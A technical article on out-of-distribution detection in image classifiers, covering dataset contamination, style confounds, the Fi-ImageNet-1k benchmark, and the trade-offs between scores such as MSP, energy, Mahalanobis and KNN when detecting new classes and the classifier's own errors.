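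They also provide 17 "unit tests", each with 400 artificial images that any detector should reject, such as the all-black frames of a broken camera. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images. The ConvNeXt with Mahalanobis accepted every black, white and grey image, while MSP on the same network rejected them all. Averaging these results with the others would hide a fault that an engineer could easily encounter.

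### Known objects among the OOD images

An OOD dataset is contaminated if some of its images show an object from a known class. Sometimes a whole class overlaps. For example, the scene dataset Places includes hayfields, and "hay" is an ImageNet-1K class. In other cases the known object is incidental, as when an image from the "striped" class of the Textures dataset shows a zebra.

Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of eleven OOD datasets and published the clean ones. The table shows the contamination they found alongside Rozumnyi and colleagues' results for EVA02-L. Each result is again from whichever of 21 detectors performed best.

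| OOD dataset | Images with a known object | FPR95, full dataset | FPR95, clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| 360OpenSet | 26.9% | 11.9% | 7.2% |
| COOD | 38.2% | 13.8% | 9.0% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 18.0% | 12.3% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% | 9.2% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 30.0% | 7.3% |
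| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| Species | 57.0% | 40.2% | 15.1% |
| IN1k-OOD | 32.1% | 48.2% | 35.7% |

The clean subsets hold only 151 to 383 images each, so their figures are uncertain by a few points. The overall effect is still clear, as the average FPR95 falls from 22.6% to 12.2%.

If a share $c$ of the dataset shows known objects, the detector accepts a share $a$ of those images, and its true false positive rate on the rest is $f$, the benchmark reports

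$$\text{FPR}_{\text{measured}} = (1-c)\,f + c\,a$$

On Species, with $c = 0.57$, a detector that rejected every genuine OOD image would still get a measured FPR95 of 28.5% if it accepted half of the contaminating images. If a better classifier recognised more of the known objects and raised $a$ to 0.9, the measured rate would rise to 51.3%, so contamination penalises better recognition. In one photograph of a flying fox, a ViT recognised the oranges in the background. "Orange" is an ImageNet-1K class, but the benchmark counted the ViT's acceptance of the image as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, and the benchmark counted its rejection of the image as correct.

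### Differences in image style

OOD images often come from a different source than the ID images and differ in subject, framing and processing. A detector can separate the two datasets through these differences without responding to the new classes.

To measure this, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, took OOD images from ImageNet-21K, which shares its collection process with ImageNet-1K. They compared results on these images with results on OpenImage-O, which comes from another source. The figures are AUROC, averaged over 13 convolutional networks. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how unusual the features are, and ASH modifies the features before computing an energy score.

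| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% |
| Max-logit | 87.9% | 80.5% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| ASH | 90.1% | 79.5% |

On OpenImage-O, the newer scores beat MSP by 3.3 to 5.5 points. On ImageNet-OOD, the largest gain is 0.7 points.

Three further experiments point to style as a cause:

- Yang and colleagues compared sketches of known classes with photographs of new ones. A detector of new classes should score the sketches higher. The chance that it did so was 46% for MSP, 32% for ViM and 26% for KNN, all worse than a coin toss.
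- They zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, a known class. The classifier remained 98% confident in the right label, but the photograph's ViM score, which had been higher than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images, was now higher than only 62% of them.
- They ran the detectors on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing and so have no familiar classes. The detectors still tended to flag blurred images as OOD and noisy ones as ID. On ImageNet-OOD they performed at chance, as they should.

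These experiments show that the scores respond to style, but they don't show how much of the gain on OpenImage-O comes from style, because the two datasets also contain different classes. The finding that newer scores hardly help may also apply only to these networks, which were all trained on ImageNet-1K alone. The ViT in the NINCO results was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, and with that network Mahalanobis nearly halved the FPR95 of MSP. However, most of NINCO's images come from outside ImageNet, so style could have contributed to that gain too.

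### How the benchmarks changed

In 2022, *OpenOOD* divided its OOD datasets into near-OOD, which differ only in having new classes, and far-OOD, which also have an obvious change of style. Researchers could then see when a detector did well only on the stylistically different images. The split did not remove most of the test images that were labeled OOD but contained in-distribution classes.

To keep contamination out of NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected every image themselves, with a ViT's top five predictions beside it as a reminder of the 1,000 known classes. They discarded any image in which a known object was even partly visible, as well as doubtful cases. For example, they excluded Sumatran orangutans because the ImageNet-1K class "orangutan" has the scientific name of the Bornean species, but its other names fit both species.

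Zhang and colleagues adopted NINCO for the second version of OpenOOD, also in 2023. They excluded older datasets whose images had obvious artefacts, and they added a test that counts corrupted, restyled and resampled images of known classes as ID, so a detector scores lower if it rejects an unusual style. Their ImageNet-1K benchmark still has two weaknesses. Its near-OOD result is the average of NINCO and SSB-hard, and about 42% of SSB-hard's images show known objects. They also assigned datasets to the near and far groups by how well detectors performed on them, so the grouping itself partly explains the lower scores on the near group.

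ImageNet-OOD, released that October, addressed both faults. Its 31,807 images belong to 637 classes of ImageNet-21K. Yang and colleagues removed every class that was a broader or narrower version of an ImageNet-1K class, then spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart from the known ones by eye. They excluded violas because annotators confuse them with violins. They also excluded all living things because the category tree behind ImageNet handles them inconsistently (it does not list cattle under herbivores). The dataset is cleaner as a result, but it cannot show whether a detector mistakes one animal for another, which is where NINCO found some of the worst failures.

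### Fi-ImageNet-1k: OOD images inside ImageNet

The OOD images in Fi-ImageNet-1k, which Rozumnyi and colleagues presented in September 2026, come from the ImageNet-1K validation set. A re-annotation project, ReImageNet, had reviewed all 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without a known class. Some of these show things that ImageNet-1K has no class for, such as a Denison barb, a fish that had been labeled "electric ray". These images went through the same collection process as the ID images, so large differences in style are unlikely.

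Two annotators judged each of the 2,597 images independently. For each image, they had the original label, a description written by the language model GPT-5.4, reverse image search results, and two lists of known classes to rule out. One list contained the classes that a vision model ranked closest to the image, and the other contained classes that people often confuse with the original label. If the two annotators disagreed, a third joined them, and the image received a verdict only if all three agreed. An image counted as OOD only if the annotators could name what it showed and no object from a known class was visible anywhere in it.

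They confirmed 655 images as OOD, covering 522 classes. Another 962 contained a known object, and they left out 980 that remained ambiguous. Earlier annotators had explicitly marked 474 images as belonging to no ImageNet-1K class, but only 205 of these were confirmed as OOD, and 197 contained a known object. In 358 of the 655 OOD images, the object is closely related to the class it was originally labelled as, such as a tayra labelled "weasel". Other labels are further off, such as "wool" for a cloudy sky.

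The paper's summary says that no combination of classifier and detector achieved an FPR95 below 51%. That figure comes from a vision-language model, which compares an image with written class names and had no training specific to ImageNet. Its detector, NegLabel, adds a list of names for things outside the known classes. With $a(x,t)$ for the exponentiated similarity between image $x$ and name $t$, the score is the share of similarity that falls on the known names:

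$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{known}} a(x,t)}{\sum_{t \in \text{known}} a(x,t) + \sum_{t \in \text{negative}} a(x,t)}$$

| System | Best FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Supervised classifier (DINOv3-7B) | 64.4% |
| Vision-language model, known names only | 71.8% |
| The same, with negative names from a dictionary | 68.9% |
| The same, with lookalikes of each class named by GPT-5.4 | 51.3% |
| The same, with both lists | 51.2% |
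| The same, with the correct names of the 522 OOD classes | 6.0% |

The relevant baseline for an ordinary trained classifier is therefore 64.4%, which DINOv3-7B reached with a variant of the Mahalanobis score. None of the 30 supervised classifiers that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested did better. The last row of the table shows that the model can distinguish these images once it has the right words, but this method is not a usable detector because it requires knowing the answers in advance. The gain from GPT-5.4's names may be slightly inflated, because the same model had described the images to the annotators.

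How much harder the dataset is than its predecessors depends on the metric and on the classifier:

| OOD dataset | ResNet-50: FPR95 | ResNet-50: AUROC | EVA02-L: FPR95 | EVA02-L: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 59.4% | 86.5% | 16.9% | 96.7% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 64.1% | 85.6% | 18.8% | 96.2% |
| IN1k-OOD | 63.7% | 75.7% | 48.2% | 83.3% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 80.2% | 74.2% | 65.0% | 84.2% |

EVA02-L's FPR95 is 3.8 times as high on Fi-ImageNet-1k as on NINCO, the comparison the paper emphasises. For ResNet-50, it is only 1.35 times as high. By AUROC, Fi-ImageNet-1k is about as difficult as IN1k-OOD, and marginally easier for EVA02-L. But part of IN1k-OOD's difficulty comes from contamination. On its clean images, EVA02-L's AUROC rises to 91.3%, so Fi-ImageNet-1k is the hardest of the cleaned datasets on both metrics.

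EVA02-L may also have an advantage on ImageNet-OOD because it trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of that dataset's images, and so may have already learned their classes. DINOv3-7B, which was pretrained without labels, has an FPR95 only slightly higher than EVA02-L's on NINCO (18.1%) but twice EVA02-L's on ImageNet-OOD (38.4%).

Fi-ImageNet-1k has only 655 images, but at an FPR95 of 65% this gives a standard error of 1.9 points, far below the gap to the other datasets. That standard error is still too large to separate the best detectors, which often differ by less than three points. The dataset also has little more than one image per class, too few to report results by class.

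The more serious limit is how the images were selected. Human labellers had already mistaken every image in the dataset for a member of a known class, so 65% is a result for unusually deceptive images and is weak evidence of how often ordinary unfamiliar images go undetected. The training images came from the same labelling process, so classifiers may have learned some of the same mistakes. The dataset is best used as a stress test for close lookalikes, alongside other datasets.

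### Assembling a test suite

A public benchmark can help to shortlist detectors, but the final choice needs images that resemble what the system will receive. For the pet classifier with its cats, dogs and rabbits, the work could go as follows:

1. **Define the known classes.** Decide whether a wolf counts as a dog, whether a drawing of a cat counts as a cat, and what the system should do with a car that has a dog in the back seat. Without such rules, annotators cannot recognise contamination.
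2. **List the OOD inputs by type.** Include what users already send by mistake, close lookalikes of each class (foxes, hares, lynxes), plainly different images such as cars and documents, and technical faults such as black frames. A language model can suggest lookalikes, as GPT-5.4 did for NegLabel.
3. **Match the source.** Collect OOD images from the same cameras and uploads as the ID images where possible. If the fox photographs have to come from a wildlife website, add cat photographs from that website as ID images. A detector that rejects both is responding to the website's style.
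4. **Inspect every image.** Have two people look for known objects independently, including in the background, with the classifier's top predictions beside the image. Set aside the images on which they cannot agree, and record how many there were.
5. **Collect enough of each type.** The standard error of FPR95 is at most $1/(2\sqrt{n})$ for $n$ OOD images, which is 5 points for 100 images and 2.5 points for 400. Even if a detector accepts none of 100 foxes, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%.
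6. **Reserve some OOD classes for tuning**, and keep them out of the final test.
7. **Report each type separately**, at the threshold the system will use. Calculate an overall average only if logs show how often each type occurs, and weight it by those frequencies. Treat the technical faults as pass or fail.

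## Why strong results on in-distribution images can go with weak detection

Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p_y$ over the training images, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_{y_i}(x_i)$$

Every $x_i$ in this sum is an ID image. The loss is low when the correct class has a clearly higher logit than the others on those images, and it has no term for a car, a fox or a black frame. Two pet classifiers could produce identical logits for every pet photograph and quite different logits for cars. They would have the same ID accuracy, calibration and mean confidence, even if one was better at rejecting cars. A real network's outputs on cars aren't arbitrary, because the same weights process pets and cars. This is presumably why MSP works at all, but the training objective doesn't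 control how well it works.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, trained two CIFAR-10 classifiers that come close to this thought experiment. The first was trained normally. For the second, half of each training batch was blurred random noise, and the loss on that noise favoured equal probabilities for all classes.

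| | Ordinary training | With noise images |
|---|---|---|
| Test error on CIFAR-10 | 8.87% | 8.87% |
| Mean MSP on CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 |
| FPR95, SVHN (house numbers) | 78.3% | 14.6% |
| FPR95, CIFAR-100 | 71.5% | 72.0% |

The first two rows are almost identical, but one classifier accepts five times as many house numbers as the other. The noise made no difference on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like the training images than noise does.

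### What the softmax discards

The softmax depends only on the differences between logits because a constant $c$ added to all of them cancels:

$$\frac{\exp(v_k + c)}{\sum_j \exp(v_j + c)} = \frac{e^c \exp(v_k)}{e^c \sum_j \exp(v_j)} = p_k$$

The logits (10, 0, 0) and (3, −7, −7) differ by a constant of 7, so both give an MSP of 0.9999. If unfamiliar images tend to have lower logits across the board, MSP cannot use that fact. Two other scores can:

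$$S_{\text{max-logit}}(x) = \max_k v_k, \qquad S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(v_k)$$

Both are about 10 for the first set of logits and about 3 for the second. They are always close to each other, since the energy score exceeds the largest logit by at most $\log K$, which is 1.1 for three classes and 6.9 for a thousand. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score as a replacement for MSP that needs no retraining. (They define energy with the opposite sign, so that familiar images have low energy.) Their argument rests on an identity:

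$$\log S_{\text{MSP}} = S_{\text{max-logit}} - S_{\text{energy}}$$

Both terms on the right tend to be higher for ID images than for OOD images, so subtracting one from the other removes part of the difference that a detector uses to separate them.

The two scores also differ from MSP when an image fits several known classes. Suppose the pet classifier receives these four images:

| Image | Logits (cat, dog, rabbit) | MSP | Max-logit | Energy |
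|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a cat | 10, 0, 0 | 0.9999 | 10 | 10.0 |
| Blurred pet, either cat or rabbit | 8, 0, 8 | 0.50 | 8 | 8.7 |
| First car | 2, 1, 0.5 | 0.63 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Second car | 3, −7, −7 | 0.9999 | 3 | 3.0 |

MSP ranks both cars above the blurred pet, while max-logit and energy rank both pets above both cars. Max-logit and energy ignore doubt between cat and rabbit, which helps here but is a drawback for finding the classifier's own errors.

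Why would unfamiliar images have lower logits in the first place? Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, point to earlier findings that images of new classes tend to have smaller features. Since the logits are $Wz + b$, a small $z$ leaves all of them near the constants in $b$. Liu and colleagues add that cross-entropy training itself raises the energy score of ID images. This is easy to check for a training step of size $\eta$ that acts directly on the logits. The step changes logit $k$ by $\eta(\mathbf{1}[k=y] - p_k)$, and therefore changes the energy score by approximately

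$$\eta\left(p_y - \sum_k p_k^2\right)$$

This is positive whenever the correct class already has the highest probability, unless all classes are tied. So the level of the logits tends to rise on ID images, but only as a by-product. Subtracting the same number from all of an image's logits changes its energy but not the loss, even if the number differs between images. Cross-entropy therefore can't enforce an alignment between energy and the probability density of the inputs, which makes it hard to accept Liu and colleagues' stronger claim that the two are theoretically aligned.

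It is also unclear how much the lost constant matters in practice. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that ID and OOD images often have similar mean logits, and that OOD images differ mainly in having flatter logits. If every image had the same mean logit, max-logit would rank images by the gap between the largest logit and the mean, a gap the softmax preserves. Any advantage of max-logit over MSP would then have to come from cases like the blurred pet.

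The measured gains are real but uneven. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, Liu and colleagues compared the two scores on six OOD datasets, three of which are shown here with the average of all six:

| OOD dataset | FPR95: MSP | FPR95: energy | AUROC: MSP | AUROC: energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN-Crop (scenes) | 30.8% | 8.3% | 95.7% | 98.4% |
| SVHN | 48.5% | 35.6% | 91.9% | 91.0% |
| Textures | 59.3% | 52.8% | 88.5% | 85.2% |
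| Average of all six | 51.0% | 33.0% | 90.9% | 91.9% |

Energy lowers the average FPR95 by 18 points but raises the average AUROC by only one point. On Textures and SVHN, it improves FPR95 but worsens AUROC, which measures the overall ranking. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 image and a house number have MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99 and energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. The gap in energy is wider, but MSP also ranks this pair correctly.

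Results elsewhere are mixed. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) found that max-logit beat earlier detectors in all its large-scale tests. But max-logit was hardly better than MSP on the carefully matched ImageNet-OOD images. In a study of plant diseases, energy scoring without retraining barely helped.

### Confidence far from the training data

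Hein and colleagues proved that a large family of networks becomes almost certain of some class if an input moves far enough away from the training data. The family covers most convolutional networks that use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The proof has four steps:

1. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant, $v(x) = Vx + a$.
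2. Multiply all the values in an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$. The scaled inputs $\alpha x$ move outwards along a straight line. Because the regions are convex, the line can't return to a region that it has left, and because there are finitely many of them, it eventually stays in one region for good.
3. In that last region, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha s_k + a_k$, where the slope $s_k$ is row $k$ of $V$ multiplied by $x$. The class $k^*$ with the largest slope pulls ahead, and its lead grows in proportion to $\alpha$.
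4. The probability of that class therefore approaches 1:

$$p_{k^*} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \neq k^*} \exp\left(-\alpha(s_{k^*} - s_k) + a_k - a_{k^*}\right)} \to 1$$

For example, if the slopes are 0.3, 0.1 and 0 and the constants are zero, MSP is 0.84 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.99995 at $\alpha = 50$.

The theorem requires the largest slope to be unique, which is true in almost every direction as long as no two rows of $V$ are identical. Hein and colleagues consider identical rows very unlikely in a normally trained network. The theorem also requires an input that can grow without limit. This condition is more restrictive because pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to images.

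An experiment by Hein and colleagues suggests that images are affected anyway. They scaled up random noise images until the classifier's MSP reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. They then forced the scaled images back into the valid pixel range. On each of four classifiers, at least 98.7% of the resulting images still had an MSP above 95%.

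Dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ doesn't remove the problem, since it only replaces $\alpha$ with $\alpha/T$. Training on noise helps within the range of valid images. When training also searched around each noise image for the most confident input nearby, the share of overconfident images fell from 99.9% to 3.4% for CIFAR-10, but only to 50.2% for SVHN. Outside the range of valid images, the theorem still holds for the retrained network. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, similarly concluded that classifiers trained to have low confidence on outliers in the sparse regions of the ID data can still be arbitrarily confident far from that data.

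Because of its architecture, a radial basis function network gives each of the $K$ classes a probability of about $1/K$ when an input is far from all the training examples. Each logit is a weighted sum of bumps centred on those examples, so every logit approaches zero far from them.

Max-logit and energy don't always solve the problem. If the logits have slopes of 0.3, 0.1 and 0, both scores grow with $\alpha$, and a distant input eventually scores higher than every pet image. If the slopes are −0.1, −0.3 and −0.4, MSP still approaches 1, but max-logit and energy scores fall without limit, so a detector using either one eventually rejects the input. Which case applies depends on the network and the direction.

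The theorem explains extreme failures better than everyday ones. A photograph of a fox has the same range of pixel values as a photograph of a dog, and a classifier that accepts the fox has probably learned features that the two animals share. On photographs from other datasets, Hein and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier had a mean MSP of 0.74 to 0.80, well below its 0.95 on CIFAR-10, but the scores overlapped so much that FPR95 was between 67% and 78%.

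### Distance scores

A detector can also ignore the logits and measure how far an image's features $z$ lie from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis score, which appeared in the NINCO results, comes from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). The original version also perturbs the image slightly and combines the distances from several layers of the network. The nearest-neighbour score (KNN), from *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022), first rescales every list of features to length 1 and then uses the distance to the $k$-th closest training image:

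$$S_{\text{KNN}}(x) = -\lVert \tilde{z} - \tilde{z}_{(k)} \rVert_2, \qquad \tilde{z} = \frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert_2}$$

The Mahalanobis score treats each class as a single cloud of points around its mean, with the same shape for all classes. It should fail when a class isn't like that. Suppose that long-haired cats have a feature value near −3 and hairless cats a value near 3. The class mean is 0, so an OOD image with a value of 0 gets the best possible score, although no cat has a value near 0. The shared shape is also too wide for classes whose features vary little and too narrow for those whose features vary a lot.

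KNN makes no assumption about the shape of a class, but it depends on how many training images lie nearby. If $k$ is 50 and the training set has only 20 photographs of a rare dog breed, the 50th neighbour of a new photograph of that breed must show something else, and the detector may reject the new photograph. Rescaling also discards the length of $z$. If a car's features point in the same direction as a cat's but are half as long, KNN gives the two images the same score. Max-logit could separate them, since the car's logits would be smaller.

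Distance-based detectors can help far from the data, where the softmax fails. Along the straight line in the proof, the features of a ReLU network also eventually grow in proportion to $\alpha$, unless they stop changing. If they grow, the Mahalanobis distance increases without limit, so the detector eventually rejects the input. KNN may still accept it, because the rescaled features approach a fixed direction that may be close to a known class.

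If a network gives two images the same features, no distance score can separate them. A network can learn to tell cats, dogs and rabbits apart without encoding what distinguishes a dog from a fox. This may be why the Mahalanobis score rejected most of NINCO's silverfish images with one network and accepted most of them with another.

### Accuracy and detection

A more accurate classifier might also be better at detecting new classes. Vaze and colleagues tested this on open-set recognition, where a classifier trains on some of a dataset's classes and has to recognise images from the others as new. Across the standard small benchmarks, accuracy and AUROC correlated at 0.95. Part of the correlation comes from the datasets, since both tasks are easy on handwritten digits and hard on TinyImageNet, a small subset of ImageNet. But accuracy and AUROC were also related within single datasets. Longer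 training, stronger augmentation and label smoothing raised the AUROC of MSP on TinyImageNet from 57.7% to 82.7%. Across six benchmarks, the better training added 13.9 points on average, and switching from MSP to max-logit added another 1.7.

On ImageNet, the correlation across architectures was 0.88 for new classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. Among ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99.

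Vaze and colleagues explain the relation between accuracy and detection through calibration. Cross-entropy gives calibrated probabilities in the limit of infinite data, so a classifier with a lower test error should be better calibrated, and its low confidence should be a better sign of a new class. The last step doesn't follow, because calibration concerns only ID images.

In *One Model, Many Behaviors* (January 2026), Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger separated the effect of training from that of architecture by comparing 56 ResNet-50 classifiers trained on ImageNet that differed only in their training recipe. The recipes included data augmentation, contrastive learning, longer schedules and adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to fool it. They tested each classifier with 21 detectors on eight OOD datasets, ranging from NINCO to handwritten digits and artificial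 images.

Average AUROC rose with accuracy up to 76.2%, the level of the original ResNet-50 recipe, and then declined slightly. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 for classifiers below that level, −0.08 for those above it and 0.04 overall. Most classifiers in the lower group were adversarially trained, and the strongest forms of that training reduced both accuracy and detection, so the rise may reflect adversarial training more than accuracy in general. Above 76.2%, accuracy barely predicted detection, so the slight decline gives little reason to avoid accurate classifiers.

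Some of the decline could come from contaminated test sets, such as SSB-hard and Textures among the eight datasets, because a classifier scores worse on them when it recognises known objects. Contamination can't explain all of it, since the same rise and fall appeared on handwritten digits and artificial images.

Much of the rise for MSP follows from arithmetic. If a share $a$ of the ID images is correctly classified, then

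$$\text{AUROC} = a \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{correct vs. OOD}} + (1-a) \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{misclassified vs. OOD}}$$

Krumpl and colleagues report the two parts for three detectors, averaged over all classifiers. GRAM, the third of them, compares correlations between features in many layers with those of the training images. The last two columns apply the formula at two levels of accuracy, assuming that the parts stay the same:

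| Detector | Correct ID vs. OOD | Misclassified ID vs. OOD | AUROC at 60% accuracy | AUROC at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.7% | 67.7% | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| KNN | 89.1% | 84.0% | 87.1% | 88.1% |
| GRAM | 89.7% | 89.7% | 89.7% | 89.7% |

Correcting a classifier's mistakes raises AUROC by almost five points with MSP, even if the classifier gets no better at recognising unfamiliar images, but makes no difference with GRAM. The earlier view that a better classifier is a better detector therefore holds best for MSP and similar scores, for classifiers that start out weak, and for larger networks trained in the same way. It doesn't hold when the network stays the same and only the training recipe changes.

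Some training recipes that raise accuracy also damage the signals detectors use. Two examples are MixUp, which blends two training images and their labels, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. Krumpl and colleagues found that such recipes compress the features and narrow the range of the largest logits, so ID and OOD images overlap more. A plausible reason is that training on a target of half cat and half dog discourages one dominant logit.

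How much detection suffers depends on the detector. ReAct, which clips unusually large feature values, and SCALE, which rescales the features of each image, lost the most at high accuracy, while GRAM lost very little. The particular combination of recipe and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either did alone, and the type of OOD image explained 34%. SCALE still had the best average rank over all 56 classifiers, so it remains worth considering, but its sensitivity is a reason to test it on the classifier in question. For classifiers trained with heavy augmentation, Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors based on distances or feature statistics, such as KNN and GRAM. Their main results cover only one architecture, although a preliminary test on Vision Transformers gave consistent results.

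Changing the loss function itself has not brought a consistent improvement either. Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, trained ResNet-18 classifiers with cross-entropy and three alternatives. Prototype loss pulls the features of each image towards a learned centre for its class. Triplet loss makes images of the same class lie closer together than images of different classes. Average precision (AP) loss ranks the images of a class above all others. The results are averages of five runs:

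| ID dataset | Loss | Accuracy | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 95.0% | 88.2% | 91.0% |
| | Prototype | 95.1% | 87.9% | 91.3% |
| | Triplet | 93.6% | 88.9% | 92.3% |
| | AP | 94.9% | 88.8% | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 77.1% | 80.9% | 80.5% |
| | Prototype | 78.2% | 80.0% | 79.9% |
| | Triplet | 69.0% | 77.0% | 80.5% |
| | AP | 77.2% | 79.3% | 77.7% |
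| ImageNet-200 | Cross-entropy | 86.7% | 83.5% | 91.2% |
| | Prototype | 86.1% | 80.8% | 89.7% |
| | Triplet | 68.1% | 74.4% | 84.7% |
| | AP | 86.7% | 82.5% | 90.5% |

Higher accuracy again did not reliably mean better detection. On CIFAR-100, prototype loss gave the most accurate classifier but not the best detection, and triplet loss matched cross-entropy at detecting far-OOD images despite being eight points less accurate. None of the four losses uses OOD images, so none directly trains the network to separate them from in-distribution images. Genç and colleagues conclude that cross-entropy is the most reliable default of the four. However, their comparison can't isolate the effect of the loss, because they scored images by distance to the nearest training image for triplet loss, and by MSP or the entropy of the class probabilities for the others. A different score on the same networks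 could change the ranking of the losses.

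## Why better detection can mean worse recognition of the classifier's own errors

An OOD benchmark counts misclassified ID images among those the detector should accept, so a new score can raise AUROC either by lowering the scores of unfamiliar images relative to those of correctly labelled pets, or by raising the scores of mislabelled pets towards those of the correct ones. Xia and Bouganis point out that the second change harms a user who wants to reject wrong labels.

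Suppose the pet classifier receives four pets that it labels correctly (C), two that it mislabels (M) and two cars (O). Two scores rank the eight images, highest first:

| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | C C C O C O M M | C C M C M O C O |
| AUROC, all ID against OOD | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| AUROC, correct ID against OOD | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| AUROC, correct against misclassified ID | 1.00 | 0.63 |
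| AURC (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Score B looks far better on an OOD benchmark only because it places the two mislabelled pets above the cars. Without those pets, both scores rank the images C C C O C O, so B is no better at telling a car from a correctly labelled pet. With B, a user who accepts the top three images now gets a wrong label among them.

The energy score can have the same effect. The blurred pet that could be a cat or a rabbit scored 8.7, close to the 10.0 for a clear cat, even though the classifier has an even chance of mislabelling the blurred image.

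### The ideal rule for each task

Zhu and colleagues trace the conflict to the best possible decision rule for each task. For error detection, suppose that an accepted wrong label costs 1 and any rejection costs $c$, a number between 0 and 1. Accepting an image costs $1 - \max_y P(y \mid x)$ on average, where $P(y \mid x)$ is the true probability of class $y$, so the system should accept when

$$\max_y P(y \mid x) \ge 1 - c$$

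This is Chow's rule. For OOD detection, suppose that accepting an OOD image and rejecting an ID image cost the same, and let $\pi$ be the share of inputs that are OOD. The detector should accept when the image is more likely to be ID than OOD, that is, when $(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{in}}(x) > \pi\,p_{\text{out}}(x)$. In terms of the density ratio, the condition is

$$\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} < \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

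Chow's rule depends only on how the classes compare with each other. The density-ratio rule doesn't mention classes at all.

A classifier with a single feature shows how much OOD detection and recognition of the classifier's own errors can diverge. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, and the feature is normally distributed with a mean of −2 for cats and 2 for dogs and a standard deviation of 1 for both. OOD images make up half of all inputs, and their feature values are spread evenly between −10 and 10. Each rejection incurs a loss of 0.1.

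| Feature value | Probability of the likelier class | Density ratio | Chow's rule | Density-ratio rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (typical dog) | 0.9997 | 0.25 | Accept | Accept |
| 0 (halfway between) | 0.50 | 0.93 | Reject | Accept |
| 6 (far beyond the dogs) | nearly 1 | about 750 | Accept | Reject |

Chow's rule requires a score that ranks the image at 6 above the image at 0, and the density-ratio rule requires the reverse, so no single score can satisfy both.

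The rules sometimes agree. If the cats and dogs lay around −4 and 4 instead, almost no pets would have a value near 0. The density ratio there would be about 370, and both rules would reject the image. Zhu and colleagues cite this agreement to explain why MSP is a reasonable baseline for both tasks. MSP fails on OOD images that lie beyond the known classes instead of between them.

Both rules require the true probabilities, which no real system has. Zhu and colleagues treat the energy score as an approximation to the density-ratio rule, but cross-entropy training doesn't guarantee that energy tracks the density of the inputs. The rules explain why a conflict is possible, but its size with real scores has to be measured.

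### Single scores on ImageNet-200

Xia and Bouganis measured the two separations independently. They trained a ResNet-50 five times on ImageNet-200, a subset of 200 ImageNet-1K classes, and averaged the results. The classifier misclassified 19% of the test images. The OOD images came from nine datasets, ranging from ImageNet classes similar to the known ones to tissue slides and random noise. They left out several common datasets after finding ID images in them.

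The table gives AUROC and, in brackets, the share of unwanted images the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of correctly classified images. The OOD column gives averages over the nine datasets. GradNorm multiplies a softmax-based score by the size of the features. Residual measures how much of an image's features lies outside the directions in which ID features mainly vary.

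| Score | Correct against misclassified ID | Correct ID against OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.4% (52.1%) | 91.0% (43.3%) |
| Energy | 82.1% (69.8%) | 92.1% (35.3%) |
| ViM | 80.6% (78.1%) | 92.3% (38.1%) |
| GradNorm | 60.2% (87.9%) | 85.2% (44.4%) |
| Residual | 47.6% (96.5%) | 58.5% (79.0%) |

Energy and ViM lose eight to ten points of AUROC on the classifier's errors and gain little more than one point on OOD images. Residual detects errors no better than chance. Xia and Bouganis had expected this, because Residual doesn't use the classification layer and so has little connection to the class probabilities. The loss also occurs with a DenseNet-121, where AUROC on errors was 90.3% for MSP, 82.1% for energy and 76.6% for ViM.

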